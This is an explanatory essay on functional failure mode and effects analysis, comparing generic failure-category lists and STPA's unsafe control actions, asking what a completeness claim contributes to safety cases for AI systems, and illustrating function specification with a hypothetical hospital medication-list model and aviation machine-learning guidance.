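# Generic Failure Categories in Functional FMEA of AI Systems, and What a Claim of Completeness Is Worth

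## Functional FMEA and why a safety case needs a complete list of failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for identifying, before a system goes into service, how it might fail and what the consequences would be. Analysts list the ways each piece of the system can go wrong, and record each failure's possible causes, effects and existing protections on a worksheet. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page for safety engineers, *FMEA/FMECA*, the US military issued the first procedure in 1949 and NASA used the method in the Apollo programme; many other industries, especially car makers, later adopted it. In functional FMEA, analysts start from what a system has to do rather than from its parts. That makes it a natural candidate for AI models, whose internals are hard to divide into parts.

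The same UK Ministry of Defence page includes an extract from the worksheet for a ship's ballast system. One row concerns a sea chest, the recess in the hull through which seawater enters the ballast tanks. The original row starts from the sea chest and merges the columns for failure mode and cause. With the function first and the two columns apart, it looks like this:

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Other safeguards |
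|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the ballast tanks under gravity | Tanks do not fill | Blocked sea chest | Reduced stability, change of heel or trim, higher stress on the hull | Valve position indicators, tank level sensors, the angle of the ship in severe cases | Steam-cleaning of the chest; three other sea chests |

The function is what the item has to do, stated as an output required under given conditions. A failure mode is a way the item can fall short of that output. The cause is whatever brings about the failure, and the effect is what results from it, first for the item and then for the ship. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits the failure or its effects. Detection is therefore a safeguard too, although most worksheets give it a separate column.

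What counts as a mode and what counts as a cause depends on the level at which the analyst is working. To an engineer looking only at the sea chest, "blocked" is the failure mode and an empty tank is its effect. To an engineer looking at the whole ballast system, the empty tank is the failure mode and the blockage is its cause. The international standard on the method, IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), contains the same point as a general rule: the effect of a failure at one level may be the cause of a failure at the next level up. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the standard's number is IEC 60812.)

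### Listing parts and listing outputs

MIL-STD-1629A, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), describes two ways to begin, a hardware approach and a functional approach. In the hardware approach, the analyst lists items of equipment and works out how each can fail, normally starting with the parts and working up. This suits systems whose items can be identified from drawings and schematics. In the functional approach, the analyst lists the outputs each item delivers and asks how each output can fail, normally starting with the whole system and working down. The standard allows a mixture of the two for complex systems.

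An analyst who starts from parts has to know that a sea chest can clog or leak, and that the grid across its opening can break and let debris into the pipes. An analyst who starts from outputs only needs to know that the ballast tanks should fill, and can write "tanks do not fill" without having seen the ship. This functional entry can be written much earlier in a design and applies to any ballast system, but it contains less information. A clogged chest and a broken grid can both leave the tanks empty, and the crew can't tell from the entry which one to look for.

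An engineer can design some safeguards from the functional entry alone, but needs to know the cause of the failure to design others. If one sea chest is out of action, the other three help whatever the cause, provided it has not disabled them too. Steam helps only if the cause is something that steam can clear.

### Two generic lists

Analysts who work from outputs do not invent failure modes afresh for each function. They go through a short list of generic categories, worded so that they fit any function at all. The Department of Defense requires analysts to examine each output against at least these seven "typical failure conditions":

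- premature operation
- failure to start when required
- intermittent operation
- failure to stop when required
- loss of output, or a breakdown while running
- degraded output or capability
- other unique failure conditions, as the system's characteristics and operating requirements suggest

The stated purpose of the list is to help assure a complete analysis. The first six items name kinds of failure. The seventh is a residual category for any other unique conditions, which the analyst has to identify without help from the list. A later British text, the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *R&M Failure Modes, Effects (and Criticality) Analyses (FMEA/FMECA)*, repeats the first six almost word for word, drops the seventh, and adds a warning that the list is not exhaustive. In practice the two lists are much the same, since each gives the analyst six prompts and an instruction to keep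 looking.

The other list in wide use comes from the car industry. In 2019 the American Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published a joint FMEA handbook with seven categories of function failure. The first two columns below show these categories with examples, as given in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024). The third column gives the nearest condition in the military list, though the pairing is approximate.

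| AIAG and VDA category | Example | Nearest condition in MIL-STD-1629A |
|---|---|---|
| No function | Inoperable, or fails suddenly | Failure to start when required; loss of output |
| Partial function | Performance loss | Degraded output |
| Degraded function | Performance loss over time | Degraded output |
| Intermittent function | Operation starts and stops at random | Intermittent operation |
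| Unintended function | Operation without command, or at the wrong time | Premature operation; failure to stop when required |
| Exceeding function | Operation above the acceptable threshold | None by name |
| Delayed function | Operation after the intended interval | Failure to start when required |

The handbook's list is not exclusive either, as Campean and colleagues report. Exceeding function and delayed function were added only in 2019. Campean and colleagues would add an eighth category, early function, because without it one team might file a correct value that arrives too soon under "unintended" and another might file it under "intermittent". A named category prompts both teams to consider the failure and record it in the same place.

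Engineers can use generic lists before anyone has settled the design, the categories stay the same from one project to the next, and a tired analyst on the fortieth function still has to ask whether the output could come late. A list doesn't have to be strictly complete to help in these ways, since one that catches most failures is still useful.

The standards do aim higher than that, though with qualifications. The foreword to the Department of Defense standard gives the objective as identifying all modes of failure in a design, with the catastrophic and critical ones first. The body requires the analysis to cover all "probable" failures within agreed ground rules and all "predictable" failure modes at each level, and to list any omitted items with reasons. IEC's 2006 edition also aims for a comprehensive identification of all unwanted effects within the system's defined boundaries. An engineer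 who meets these requirements has searched methodically within a chosen boundary, but a safety case also needs the further claim that the search found everything.

### The premise that a safety case needs

In a safety case, the developer of a system argues step by step from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have long relied on such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable general-purpose AI models and names four components: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which these apply. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument persuades them otherwise.

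In much of such an argument, the developer typically lists the hazards, meaning the states or events of the system that can lead to harm, and shows that each one is impossible, sufficiently unlikely or under control. The developer then concludes that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues require that the claims in a safety case, if true, "collectively imply" that the system meets its objectives. Claims about the listed hazards do not imply this unless the list is complete. If *L* is the set of hazards on the list and *H* is the set of hazards the system really has, the developer needs the further premise that *H* is contained in *L*. If a single serious hazard is missing from *L*, the conclusion can be false even when every statement in the analysis is true.

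When a safety case uses a probability threshold, its list of hazards can leave out a good deal, as long as the missing hazards are rare or harmless enough. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Suppose a developer lists ten hazards and shows that each has at most a 10⁻⁹ chance per year of causing such an event. Together they contribute at most 10⁻⁸, so the argument succeeds if the missing hazards contribute less than 9 × 10⁻⁸, which is nine-tenths of the threshold. But the ten analyses, however careful, contain no information about the missing hazards, so the developer still has to support that claim some other way.

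The completeness claim in a safety case is that no relevant failure mode or hazard is missing. This claim needs its own evidence. Buhl and colleagues provide for some in their sketch of a safety case, which includes a risk identification report covering the method, the classification of risks and the outside checks on both. An FMEA is an obvious thing to include in such a report.

A safety case could not rest on FMEA alone. FMEA deals with failures mostly one at a time. The Department of Defense tells analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system and to consider a second failure mainly when the first would go undetected. The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems lists this restriction to single failures as a limitation of the method. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that most accidents involve a significant human or external contribution, which analysts do not usually enter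 as a failure mode. Some hazards also arise without any function failing. For example, a model may give a user exactly the help requested, and the user may do harm with it. Whether the worksheet has a row for that event depends on how the analyst stated the function. A complete list of failure modes can therefore omit hazards even when the analyst has done the work well.

### Why neural networks lead analysts to functional categories

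The hardware approach draws on what engineers already know about how parts fail, such as manufacturers' records of how often valves stick and seals leak. The Department of Defense calls for reliability data on the item to determine which failures are possible and probable. The data should preferably come from tests of the same equipment under the same conditions, and otherwise from a reliability handbook or experience with similar items.

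A neural network has no parts with known failure modes. It consists of a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. An analyst can identify each weight by its address, but nobody has stated what an individual weight is for, so an analyst cannot say what its failure would be. Weights also do not wear out. NASA observes in its handbook guidance on FMEA for software that software is either functional or "already broken (but no one knows it)". The chips on which a network runs do have known failure modes, which a hardware analysis can cover, but a network can still give a wrong answer on a faultless chip by carrying out exactly the computation that training produced.

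The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems recommends the functional approach for this situation, where items have no unique physical identity or the system is complex. The shortage of research on machine learning failures is another reason to use it. In a 2024 review, Campean and colleagues found a large literature on using machine learning to identify failure modes in other equipment, but only a few studies of how machine learning itself fails. Without a catalogue of parts or much record of failures, analysts can still specify what the model should output and work through the generic list.

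They are using the military list outside its intended field, since MIL-STD-1629A expressly excludes software. The current international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers software, hardware and human action, but because it is generic, it gives no specific guidance for safety applications. NASA lists "the questionable benefit of the incomplete failure modes list" among the known problems of software FMEA.

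An analyst can answer that complaint by widening the categories, but a wider category can group failures that need different protections. Campean and colleagues tried the automotive list on a cruise control that sets a car's speed from the traffic signs it recognises. They concluded that two of the seven categories, degraded and exceeding function, do not apply to an output chosen from a fixed set of values, and they placed every incorrect value under partial function. Reading a limit of 80 as 50 is then the same failure mode as reading 50 as 80, although the first error slows the car unexpectedly and the second makes it speed. An engineer would look for different causes and fit different protections for each. The ship's remedy would not work here either, because a second copy of the same network, run on the same image in the same way, will also misread the sign.

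A category broad enough to include every misread sign is too broad to help an engineer predict particular misreadings. A list of particular misreadings would be more useful, but it might be incomplete. How specific does a complete list of failures have to be before a safety argument can rely on it?

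## Why the generic categories leave nothing out

The least specific complete list of failures has one entry, "the output is not what it should be", which covers every failure of the function. An analyst can split that entry in two, and then split the halves, without losing any failures, as long as each split puts every case on one side or the other. The resulting list is complete because of how its categories are defined.

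### Splitting with yes-or-no questions

The analyst first needs a specification, which separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs for each input. For the cruise control that reads speed-limit signs, the specification might accept only the value 50 for a 50 sign, and only within half a second of the sign coming into view. In general, for each input *x* that calls for an output, the specification fixes a set *A*(*x*) of acceptable contents and a set *T*(*x*) of acceptable times. An output is acceptable if its content is in *A*(*x*) and it arrives at a time in *T*(*x*).

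The analyst asks whether an output came at all and, if it did, whether its content was right and whether its timing was right. The answers sort everything the sign reader can do into five cells:

| Output | Content | Timing | Example with a 50 sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | – | No value |
| Present | Wrong | Right | 80, on time |
| Present | Right | Wrong | 50, two seconds late |
| Present | Wrong | Wrong | 80, two seconds late |
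| Present | Right | Right | 50, on time (no failure) |

There can't be a sixth cell, since a value is either in a set or outside it. The analyst can also ask whether a failure is permanent (it recurs every time the same input arrives) or occasional. That splits the four kinds of failure into eight, which still cover every failure.

The right output may be none, for example on a stretch of road without signs. The set of acceptable contents is then empty, so silence is correct and any value the reader produces has wrong content. Content and timing can also depend on each other. Suppose a navigation system should announce "turn left" at the first junction and "turn right" at the second. If it announces "turn left" at the second junction, the content is acceptable at some point on the route and an announcement is due at that moment, but the combination is wrong. The analyst therefore has to ask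 whether the output came at a time that is right for that particular content. The announcement then falls under wrong timing, and the cells are complete again.

Most entries on the military and automotive lists fit this scheme. Loss of output is an absent output, premature operation is wrong timing, and intermittent operation is an occasional failure. But the military list has no named condition for wrong content. A sign reader that promptly reports 80 at every 50 sign has not started early, failed to stop or cut out. To make the list complete, the analyst has to either stretch "degraded output" to include any incorrect value or use the last item, "other unique failure conditions".

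### Content, timing, halt and erratic failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives a more careful version of this division. It defines a failure as an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. In a content failure, the information delivered is wrong. In a timing failure, it arrives too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. If both content and timing are wrong, the failure is a halt when the output has stopped changing and an erratic failure "otherwise". Complete silence is a special case of a halt. The classification leaves no gap here because any failure in both content and timing that is not a halt is erratic by definition.

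Two complete classifications can still put the same failure in different categories. Suppose a sign reader freezes and keeps showing 80 for the rest of the journey. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a halt, because the output no longer changes. In the table above, it is an output that is present and wrong. Both schemes are complete, but two teams using different ones would produce worksheets that don't match.

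Avižienis and colleagues also ask whether the system signals the failure, whether all its users perceive the failure in the same way, and how serious the consequences are. For a system with several users, the first two questions divide the four kinds of failure into sixteen, before grading by severity. An engineer can add more such questions where useful without making the list less complete.

They are much more cautious about causes. They classify faults, their word for the causes of errors, from eight viewpoints with two options each, such as natural or human-made and malicious or not. That gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but many make no sense. For example, a natural fault can't be malicious. They identified 31 likely combinations and added that "more combinations may be identified in the future". Engineers have to learn from experience which causes occur, whereas an output can only be right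 or wrong.

The yes-or-no answers are only as good as the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The glossary of the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* defines failure partly as non-conformance to a performance criterion and adds the note "Meaningless without performance spec". Avižienis and colleagues go further and judge failure by what the system is for, whatever its written specification. A service can meet the specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification was at fault. People may recognise this only after the event, from its consequences, so failures can be "subjective and disputable".

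An analyst therefore has to define failure against either the written specification or the intended function, and both choices have drawbacks. The written specification makes the questions clear to answer, but a harmful output that complies with it counts as a success. That output counts as a failure if the analyst uses the intended function, but nobody may have been able to identify it as one beforehand. The cells are complete under either definition, though they contain different failures.

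### Four types of unsafe control action

The boldest claim of completeness comes from a rival of FMEA. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts model a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and then look for the circumstances in which each command could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on the method, give four ways in which a command, or "control action", can be unsafe:

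- The controller does not provide it, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller provides it, and this leads to a hazard.
- The controller provides a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon, which applies only to continuous commands.

They write that these categories are "provably complete". The logic is easiest to see in Thomas's formal version in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), which has only two types, provided and not provided. In any given circumstances a controller either issues a command or does not, so no third type is possible. The categories for timing and duration are particular cases of these two. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) also treats provided and not provided as the basic types and the others as refinements.

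The guarantee depends on how the types are worded. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), which concerns nuclear power plants, rewords the second type as a command "provided when it is not needed". An aircraft's brake command might be needed, come on time and last for the right period, but be too weak. Leveson and Thomas put such a command under their second type, because the controller provided it and a hazard followed. Under the reworded list, it fits none of the four types. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) uses another list of four, which has a separate type for incorrect magnitude but none for duration. This list covers the weak command, but it covers a command that lasts too long only if the analyst reads "incorrect timing" broadly.

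### The braking example

Leveson and Thomas illustrate the four types with an autobrake, a controller that applies an aircraft's wheel brakes automatically on landing. They give six unsafe actions:

| Type | Unsafe actions of the autobrake |
|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking during the landing roll, although the crew has armed the system |
| Provided | Braking during a normal takeoff; too little braking during the landing roll; uneven braking during the landing roll |
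| Wrong time or order | Braking begins too late after touchdown |
| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The list of types is complete, but the table doesn't include every possible entry, and Leveson and Thomas label it a partial example. For instance, braking before the wheels touch the runway can burst the tyres and would belong under "wrong time", but the table has no entry for it. They also point out that a type may contain no entries, one, or several. An analyst who has written something in every row therefore can't assume that any row is finished.

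An analyst cannot derive the entries from the types. The type "provided" doesn't mention takeoff, so someone has to know that braking is dangerous once an aircraft is going too fast to stop on the runway, and that uneven braking can turn it off course. Leveson and Thomas call the context "critical", since engineers would not build in a command that was unsafe in every context. The autobrake's command, for example, is necessary on landing but dangerous on takeoff. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same point to AI systems. An AI agent's command to delete a folder, for instance, may be routine housekeeping or may destroy a company's records, depending on what is in the folder.

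Two of the entries are also missing numbers. Braking is too late if it begins more than "TBD [to be determined] seconds" after touchdown, and it stops too soon if the aircraft has not yet slowed to a "TBD taxi speed". Until engineers set these numbers, the specification is incomplete and nobody can say exactly which landings count as failures, even though the set of failure types is complete.

Thomas tried to make the search for contexts more systematic. In his example of a train's door controller, the analyst lists the variables that matter, such as whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway, and then judges every combination in a table. One combination is a train stopped at a platform with a passenger caught in the doors, where failing to open them is a hazard. If the analyst had not thought of the doorway, the table would still cover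 every combination of the remaining variables, but no row would include the trapped passenger. Thomas acknowledges that the approach is "not infallible", because it relies on the analyst to identify the relevant variables and values.

Other work on STPA supports this distinction between types and entries. *FSTPA-I* presents a formal framework for the hazard identification step and reports that it makes the results "less ambiguous and more complete" than a non-rigorous approach. The set of types is already complete, so the improvement must be in the entries analysts write under them. The search for causes is even less guaranteed to be complete. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that this part of the method "feels ad-hoc" compared with the search for unsafe commands. He formalises it partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

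### What the proof is worth to a safety case

The proof that the cells leave nothing out needs a specification but no facts about how the system behaves. It is the same for a well-tested sign reader as for one that displays random numbers. This kind of completeness is vacuous, meaning that it holds whatever the system does.

Evidence supports the claim that a system is safe to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the system is safe than if it is not. The cells are complete with probability 1 in both cases, so learning that they are complete should not change a reviewer's confidence in the system.

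If the list *L* consists of the generic cells, the proof supplies the safety case's missing premise, that the real hazards *H* all appear on *L*, for every hazard that involves a departure from the specification. But the developer still has to deal with each item on *L*. For the item "wrong content", that means showing that the model will hardly ever produce dangerously wrong content, which is a large part of what the safety case was supposed to establish. Using the generic cells therefore makes the first premise trivial, but it makes the premise that every item has been dealt with about as hard to prove as the conclusion.

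The natural solution is to divide the cell into particular failures and deal with them one at a time, as Leveson and Thomas do with takeoff, weak braking and uneven braking. But the proof does not cover the developer's list of particular failures, because whether that list is complete depends on facts about aircraft, brakes and runways.

An analyst can sometimes list every member of a cell. If a sign reader can display only ten values and one is correct, the other nine are wrong, and an engineer can work through the effect of each. That list still doesn't include possible causes of the wrong values, such as faded signs or low sun. Free text has too many wrong answers to list. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, and for most questions nearly all of them are wrong. The cell "wrong content" includes all of these wrong answers, but an analyst who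 names the cell may not have considered any of them.

### How "other" completes any list

A residual category such as "other" gives the same guarantee of completeness with less effort. For example, a list of failures for a ship's ballast system that names only "blocked sea chest" omits leaks, stuck valves and failed sensors. Adding "any other failure" completes the list without requiring any knowledge of ships, because every failure either is a blocked sea chest or is not.

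That is how the seventh item completes the military list. It can still be useful if analysts treat it as an instruction to keep looking and record what they find. If they write "none identified" beside it, they are reporting the result of a search, so a reviewer needs to know who searched, for how long and by what means. Readers can easily misread "none identified" as "none exist", particularly in the last row of a table where every other row contains an answer.

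Some residual categories have more informative names, such as "erratic" in the scheme by Avižienis and colleagues. It applies only when the output has not halted and both its content and its timing are wrong, so an engineer can infer that a monitor that looks only for silence will miss it. "Wrong content" also excludes some failures, but for a model that writes text it excludes very little of what people worry about. A false medical claim, a working recipe for a poison and a program with a hidden flaw can all arrive on time and in full. For such a model, "wrong content" looks like a finding but is about as uninformative as "other".

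### The case for complete prompts

A complete set of categories can still be useful as prompts, which is how most standards recommend using them, even if the set is complete only in a trivial sense. A team working on the sign reader will probably think first of misread signs, because people associate those failures with image recognition. A row for timing prompts the team to also consider a correct reading of 50 that arrives after the car has passed the school.

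Experience with STPA offers some evidence that prompts help. Logically, "too early" and "too late" are unnecessary, since "provided" and "not provided" already include them. Thomas keeps them as separate headings because he and his colleagues found that analysts who use them consider more kinds of unsafe control and identify more causes of accidents. Early applications of STPA had no heading for a command applied too long. Researchers added one in 2011, after a more systematic procedure revealed unsafe actions that nobody had found before. These are practitioners' reports, without counts or a control group, but they agree with the ordinary experience of using a checklist.

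Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim for STPA as a whole. They write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that FMEA and other traditional methods found, and many more. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. Their claim also covers the entire procedure, including the model of controllers and feedback, so we can't tell from it how much the four types contributed.

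A complete set of categories also helps reviewers, because an empty cell is easy to see. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to recheck every category they have marked "not applicable". In the braking example, duration applies if the brake command is continuous. If the controller sends separate commands to start and stop braking, the duration column should be empty, and the danger of braking ending too soon belongs under the timing of the stop command. If both cells are empty, a reviewer knows that the analysis is incomplete.

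The prompts can also expose gaps in the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas require analysts to link each unsafe action to a hazard already identified. If an action seems dangerous but has no hazard to link to, the analysts may have overlooked one and should consider adding it. They have to notice the action first, which a row headed "too late" makes more likely.

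## Stating what the AI model is meant to do

Every generic category describes a departure from a specification, so the analyst must first write down what the model should produce. In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI model to help write discharge summaries, the letters that describe, for a patient's own doctor, what happened in hospital and which treatments continue at home. The model drafts the list of medicines from the patient's record, which includes prescriptions, ward notes and letters from other clinics. A hospital doctor corrects the draft and signs it.

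### A statement that a reviewer can check

The hospital could state the function as "lists medicines correctly", but two reviewers might disagree about the same draft and be unable to settle it from that statement. If the draft names the blood thinner apixaban without a dose, one reviewer may call the list correct because the medicine is right, while the other may call it wrong because the patient's doctor can't prescribe from it.

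A more useful statement is: "On request, list each current medicine once, with dose, route and frequency as in the verified record, within 30 seconds." The verified record is the list that a pharmacist has checked against the prescriptions and with the patient. The pharmacist may finish it only after the doctor has asked for a draft, so the model can't simply copy it, but the hospital can use it afterwards to judge the draft. Each part of the statement gives reviewers something to compare:

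| Part of the statement | What a reviewer compares | A draft that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each current medicine | The draft with every active entry in the verified record | Apixaban is missing |
| Once | The entries in the draft with one another | Apixaban appears under its generic name and again under its brand name |
| Dose, route and frequency | Each entry with the verified record | 5 mg once a day, where the record has twice a day |
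| Within 30 seconds | The times of the request and the draft | The list appears after two minutes |

The statement still allows a harmful draft to pass. Suppose the doctors stopped another blood thinner, warfarin, when they started apixaban, but the model lists both. The draft passes because every current medicine appears once with the right details, yet a patient who takes both could bleed dangerously. Adding "and no other medicine" to the statement rules out this error. Analysts can look for other gaps by trying to invent a harmful draft that passes every check.

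With that addition, the acceptable contents for a patient are all lists that contain exactly the medicines in the verified record, in any order. The acceptable times are the first 30 seconds after the request. For a patient who takes no medicines, the hospital should require the words "no current medicines", because a doctor can't tell whether a blank list is correct or the model has produced nothing.

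The statement should also name the situations in which the hospital will use the model, since the same failure can matter more in one than in another. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, a guidance page for engineers, gives the example of an aircraft's ability to slow down on the ground. The ministry classes losing this ability without warning as catastrophic on landing, when the aircraft overruns at high speed, but as major during taxiing, when the loss leads to a low-speed collision. The hospital might likewise separate patients who go home from those who move to another hospital, where staff will check their medicines again.

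The ministry warns that analysts may miss hazards if the description leaves out "subsidiary or non-obvious functions". For example, doctors who compile a medication list by hand may notice that a patient no longer needs a sleeping tablet. If nobody has recorded that review as a purpose of the task, a hospital can lose it by automating the list, and the worksheet will show no failure.

### Tasks that nobody can specify fully

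The hospital has a verified record to check against, but developers often use machine learning for tasks with no such reference. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines this problem under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The standard rests on the assumption that engineers can fully specify what each software component should do and verify each stage of the design against that specification. A developer who trains a neural network on examples has no such specification for inputs that the examples don't cover.

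More examples may not solve the problem. A component that recognises pedestrians needs a definition of a pedestrian, and Salay and colleagues suggest that a complete one may be impossible. People seem to understand categories like this partly through rules and partly through examples. A rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall can eliminate some false detections, but it doesn't settle whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard require conventional programming where engineers can specify a function fully, and accept machine learning with partial specifications where they can't.

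Specifications are therefore often missing in machine learning, partly because developers choose it for tasks they cannot spell out. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes one exception, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. In a case like this, the algorithm can serve as the specification, because engineers can run it on any input and compare its answer with the network's.

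The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the same diagnosis in stronger terms. The specification for a learning component is a set of training examples, and it "will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on assuming smoothness, roughly that an input between two known inputs should get a response between the two known responses. This assumption may not hold for medical notes, where "continue warfarin" and "discontinue warfarin" differ by three letters but call for opposite entries in the list.

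Training examples can also conflict with the function. Suppose the hospital trains its model on old discharge summaries that usually leave out medicines bought without a prescription. A model that also leaves them out matches its examples, but it fails the function statement if the pharmacist's verified record includes them. The analyst should judge the draft by the function statement and list the old summaries as a possible cause of the failure.

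The National Academies recommend specifying more carefully how much data developers need for each situation and how that data has to vary. For the hospital, that could mean enough records of patients with many medicines, recent changes of treatment or handwritten letters. They also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, since good agreement is a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams overlook the same things. For example, two teams of hospital doctors might both forget the medicines that patients buy for themselves.

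Newer standards have not removed the difficulty. In 2024, ISO and IEC published guidance on AI and functional safety as a technical report, TR 5469, which contains no mandatory requirements. Ladkin (2024) explains in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the report separates a model, which holds what the system has learned, from the algorithm that uses the model to reach an answer. Existing safety methods can often cover the algorithm. Ladkin objects that this division doesn't fit some systems, such as NASA's experimental flight controllers. Even where it fits, it leaves the harder part, the model, unresolved. In the hospital's system, the code that runs the network could be flawless while the network omits a medicine.

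The usual software tests are also much less useful. Engineers normally measure how much of a program their tests exercise, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can exercise every neuron in a network and so achieve 100% coverage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still lists the missing specification among the challenges of AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) noted that the behaviour of learned systems "may be difficult to describe fully" through the requirements that engineers pass down from a system to its parts.

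An analyst can state a function without being able to specify it fully. Salay and colleagues accept "identify pedestrians" as a high-level requirement that engineers can trace to hazards. But when reviewers can't agree whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian, they can't agree whether the model has failed.

### Whether a trained model has failure modes

Some engineers doubt that a trained model can have failure modes even when its specification is clear. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing guidance on machine learning in aviation (ARP 6983/ED-324). Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, reported that the topic was "already controversial" there. Opinions were divided, as they had been over conventional software. Pai also thought that EASA was contradicting itself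 by accepting failure modes and failure rates for machine learning models in its draft guidance while holding that software has neither.

The argument against assigning failure modes to an AI model is that its weights do not wear out as a pump's seals do. A model that omits apixaban from a patient's medication list today would have done the same on the day of its release. On this view, the omission comes from a design fault, and a failure rate makes no sense because nothing in the model happens at random.

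But the patient's doctor receives a list without apixaban either way, and a departure from correct service is a failure even if nothing in the system has changed. Salay and colleagues accordingly treat machine learning as having one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, and conclude that failure analysis is the same for learned and programmed components.

The failure rate needs one more ingredient, the inputs that the model will meet. Let *D*(*x*) be the probability that the next patient's record is *x*, and let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the model's draft for that record is unacceptable and 0 if it is acceptable. The probability of a failure on the next request is then

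*p* = Σ *D*(*x*) · *e*(*x*), summed over all possible records.

If the model generates its words partly at random, as many language models do, *e*(*x*) can be any number from 0 to 1. If it doesn't, all the randomness in *p* comes from the patients.

Suppose the model fails on 1% of ordinary records and on 10% of records with a change of treatment in the last day. If 5% of a hospital's patients have had such a change, it fails on 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45% of requests. In a hospital where 30% have had one, the same model fails on 3.7%. The National Academies describe this problem in medical imaging, where developers train a system on patients at a university hospital and then use it at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. A failure rate therefore describes a model in a particular use, and an analyst who quotes one should name the use.

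EASA takes a similar approach in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, completed in March 2024. The developer precisely describes the desired inputs and outputs, then establishes the failure modes, including a taxonomy of failures and ways to detect them. The developer then chooses performance measures and uses them to estimate conservatively how probable each failure mode is. One method starts from the model's error on the data used to develop it and adds an allowance for how much worse the model may perform on new data.

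EASA acknowledges in a footnote that it is "challenging" to connect machine learning probabilities with safety analysis. It also cautions that these error rates are averages. In the hospital example, the average error rate is 1.45%, but for one group of patients, one draft in ten is wrong. EASA asks developers to look for conditions where errors are concentrated and find ways to deal with them.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the joint committee's seventh draft, takes the opposite position, that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The two statements seem compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets an agreed threshold. A medication model with a permitted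 error rate of 2% could then be correct software and still produce a wrong list for one patient in fifty.

For someone filling in a worksheet, the dispute is therefore mostly about terminology, since both sides have to count wrong outputs and decide how many to accept. It matters in practice when an analyst treats the model's failures like random hardware failures and relies on a second copy as a backup, because the copy will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. EASA asks developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors of the two versions are uncorrelated.

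Both aviation texts were still subject to change in September 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE had planned to publish theirs in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, but EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA released a proposed Issue 03 in June, and comments closed on 12 August. The proposal adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and systems that may operate with no human user present (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025.

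For now, both bodies also exclude machine learning from the most safety-critical functions. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially not accept it in items at design assurance levels A and B, aviation's two highest, and the committee's draft goes no higher than level C. An analyst can cite EASA for the practice of listing a model's failure modes, but no finished aviation standard supports the practice, and it has not yet been applied to the most critical systems.

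### Harm when nothing fails

The UK Ministry of Defence tells engineers to examine each function's "normal performance" first, and to ask what hazards might come from the system operating as it should. The next items on its list are degraded performance, incorrect functioning, absence of function, human error and bad timing. Normal performance corresponds to the last row of the sign reader's table, a correct output at the right time, which an analyst looking for failures will skip.

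ISO 26262 defines hazards more narrowly, as harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues found this too narrow for driver assistance and recommended a broader definition that includes harm from the way people and vehicles affect each other's behaviour. For example, a driver who relies on automated steering may gradually lose the skill to take over in an emergency. The car then becomes more dangerous even if the steering works as designed and the driver does not misuse it.

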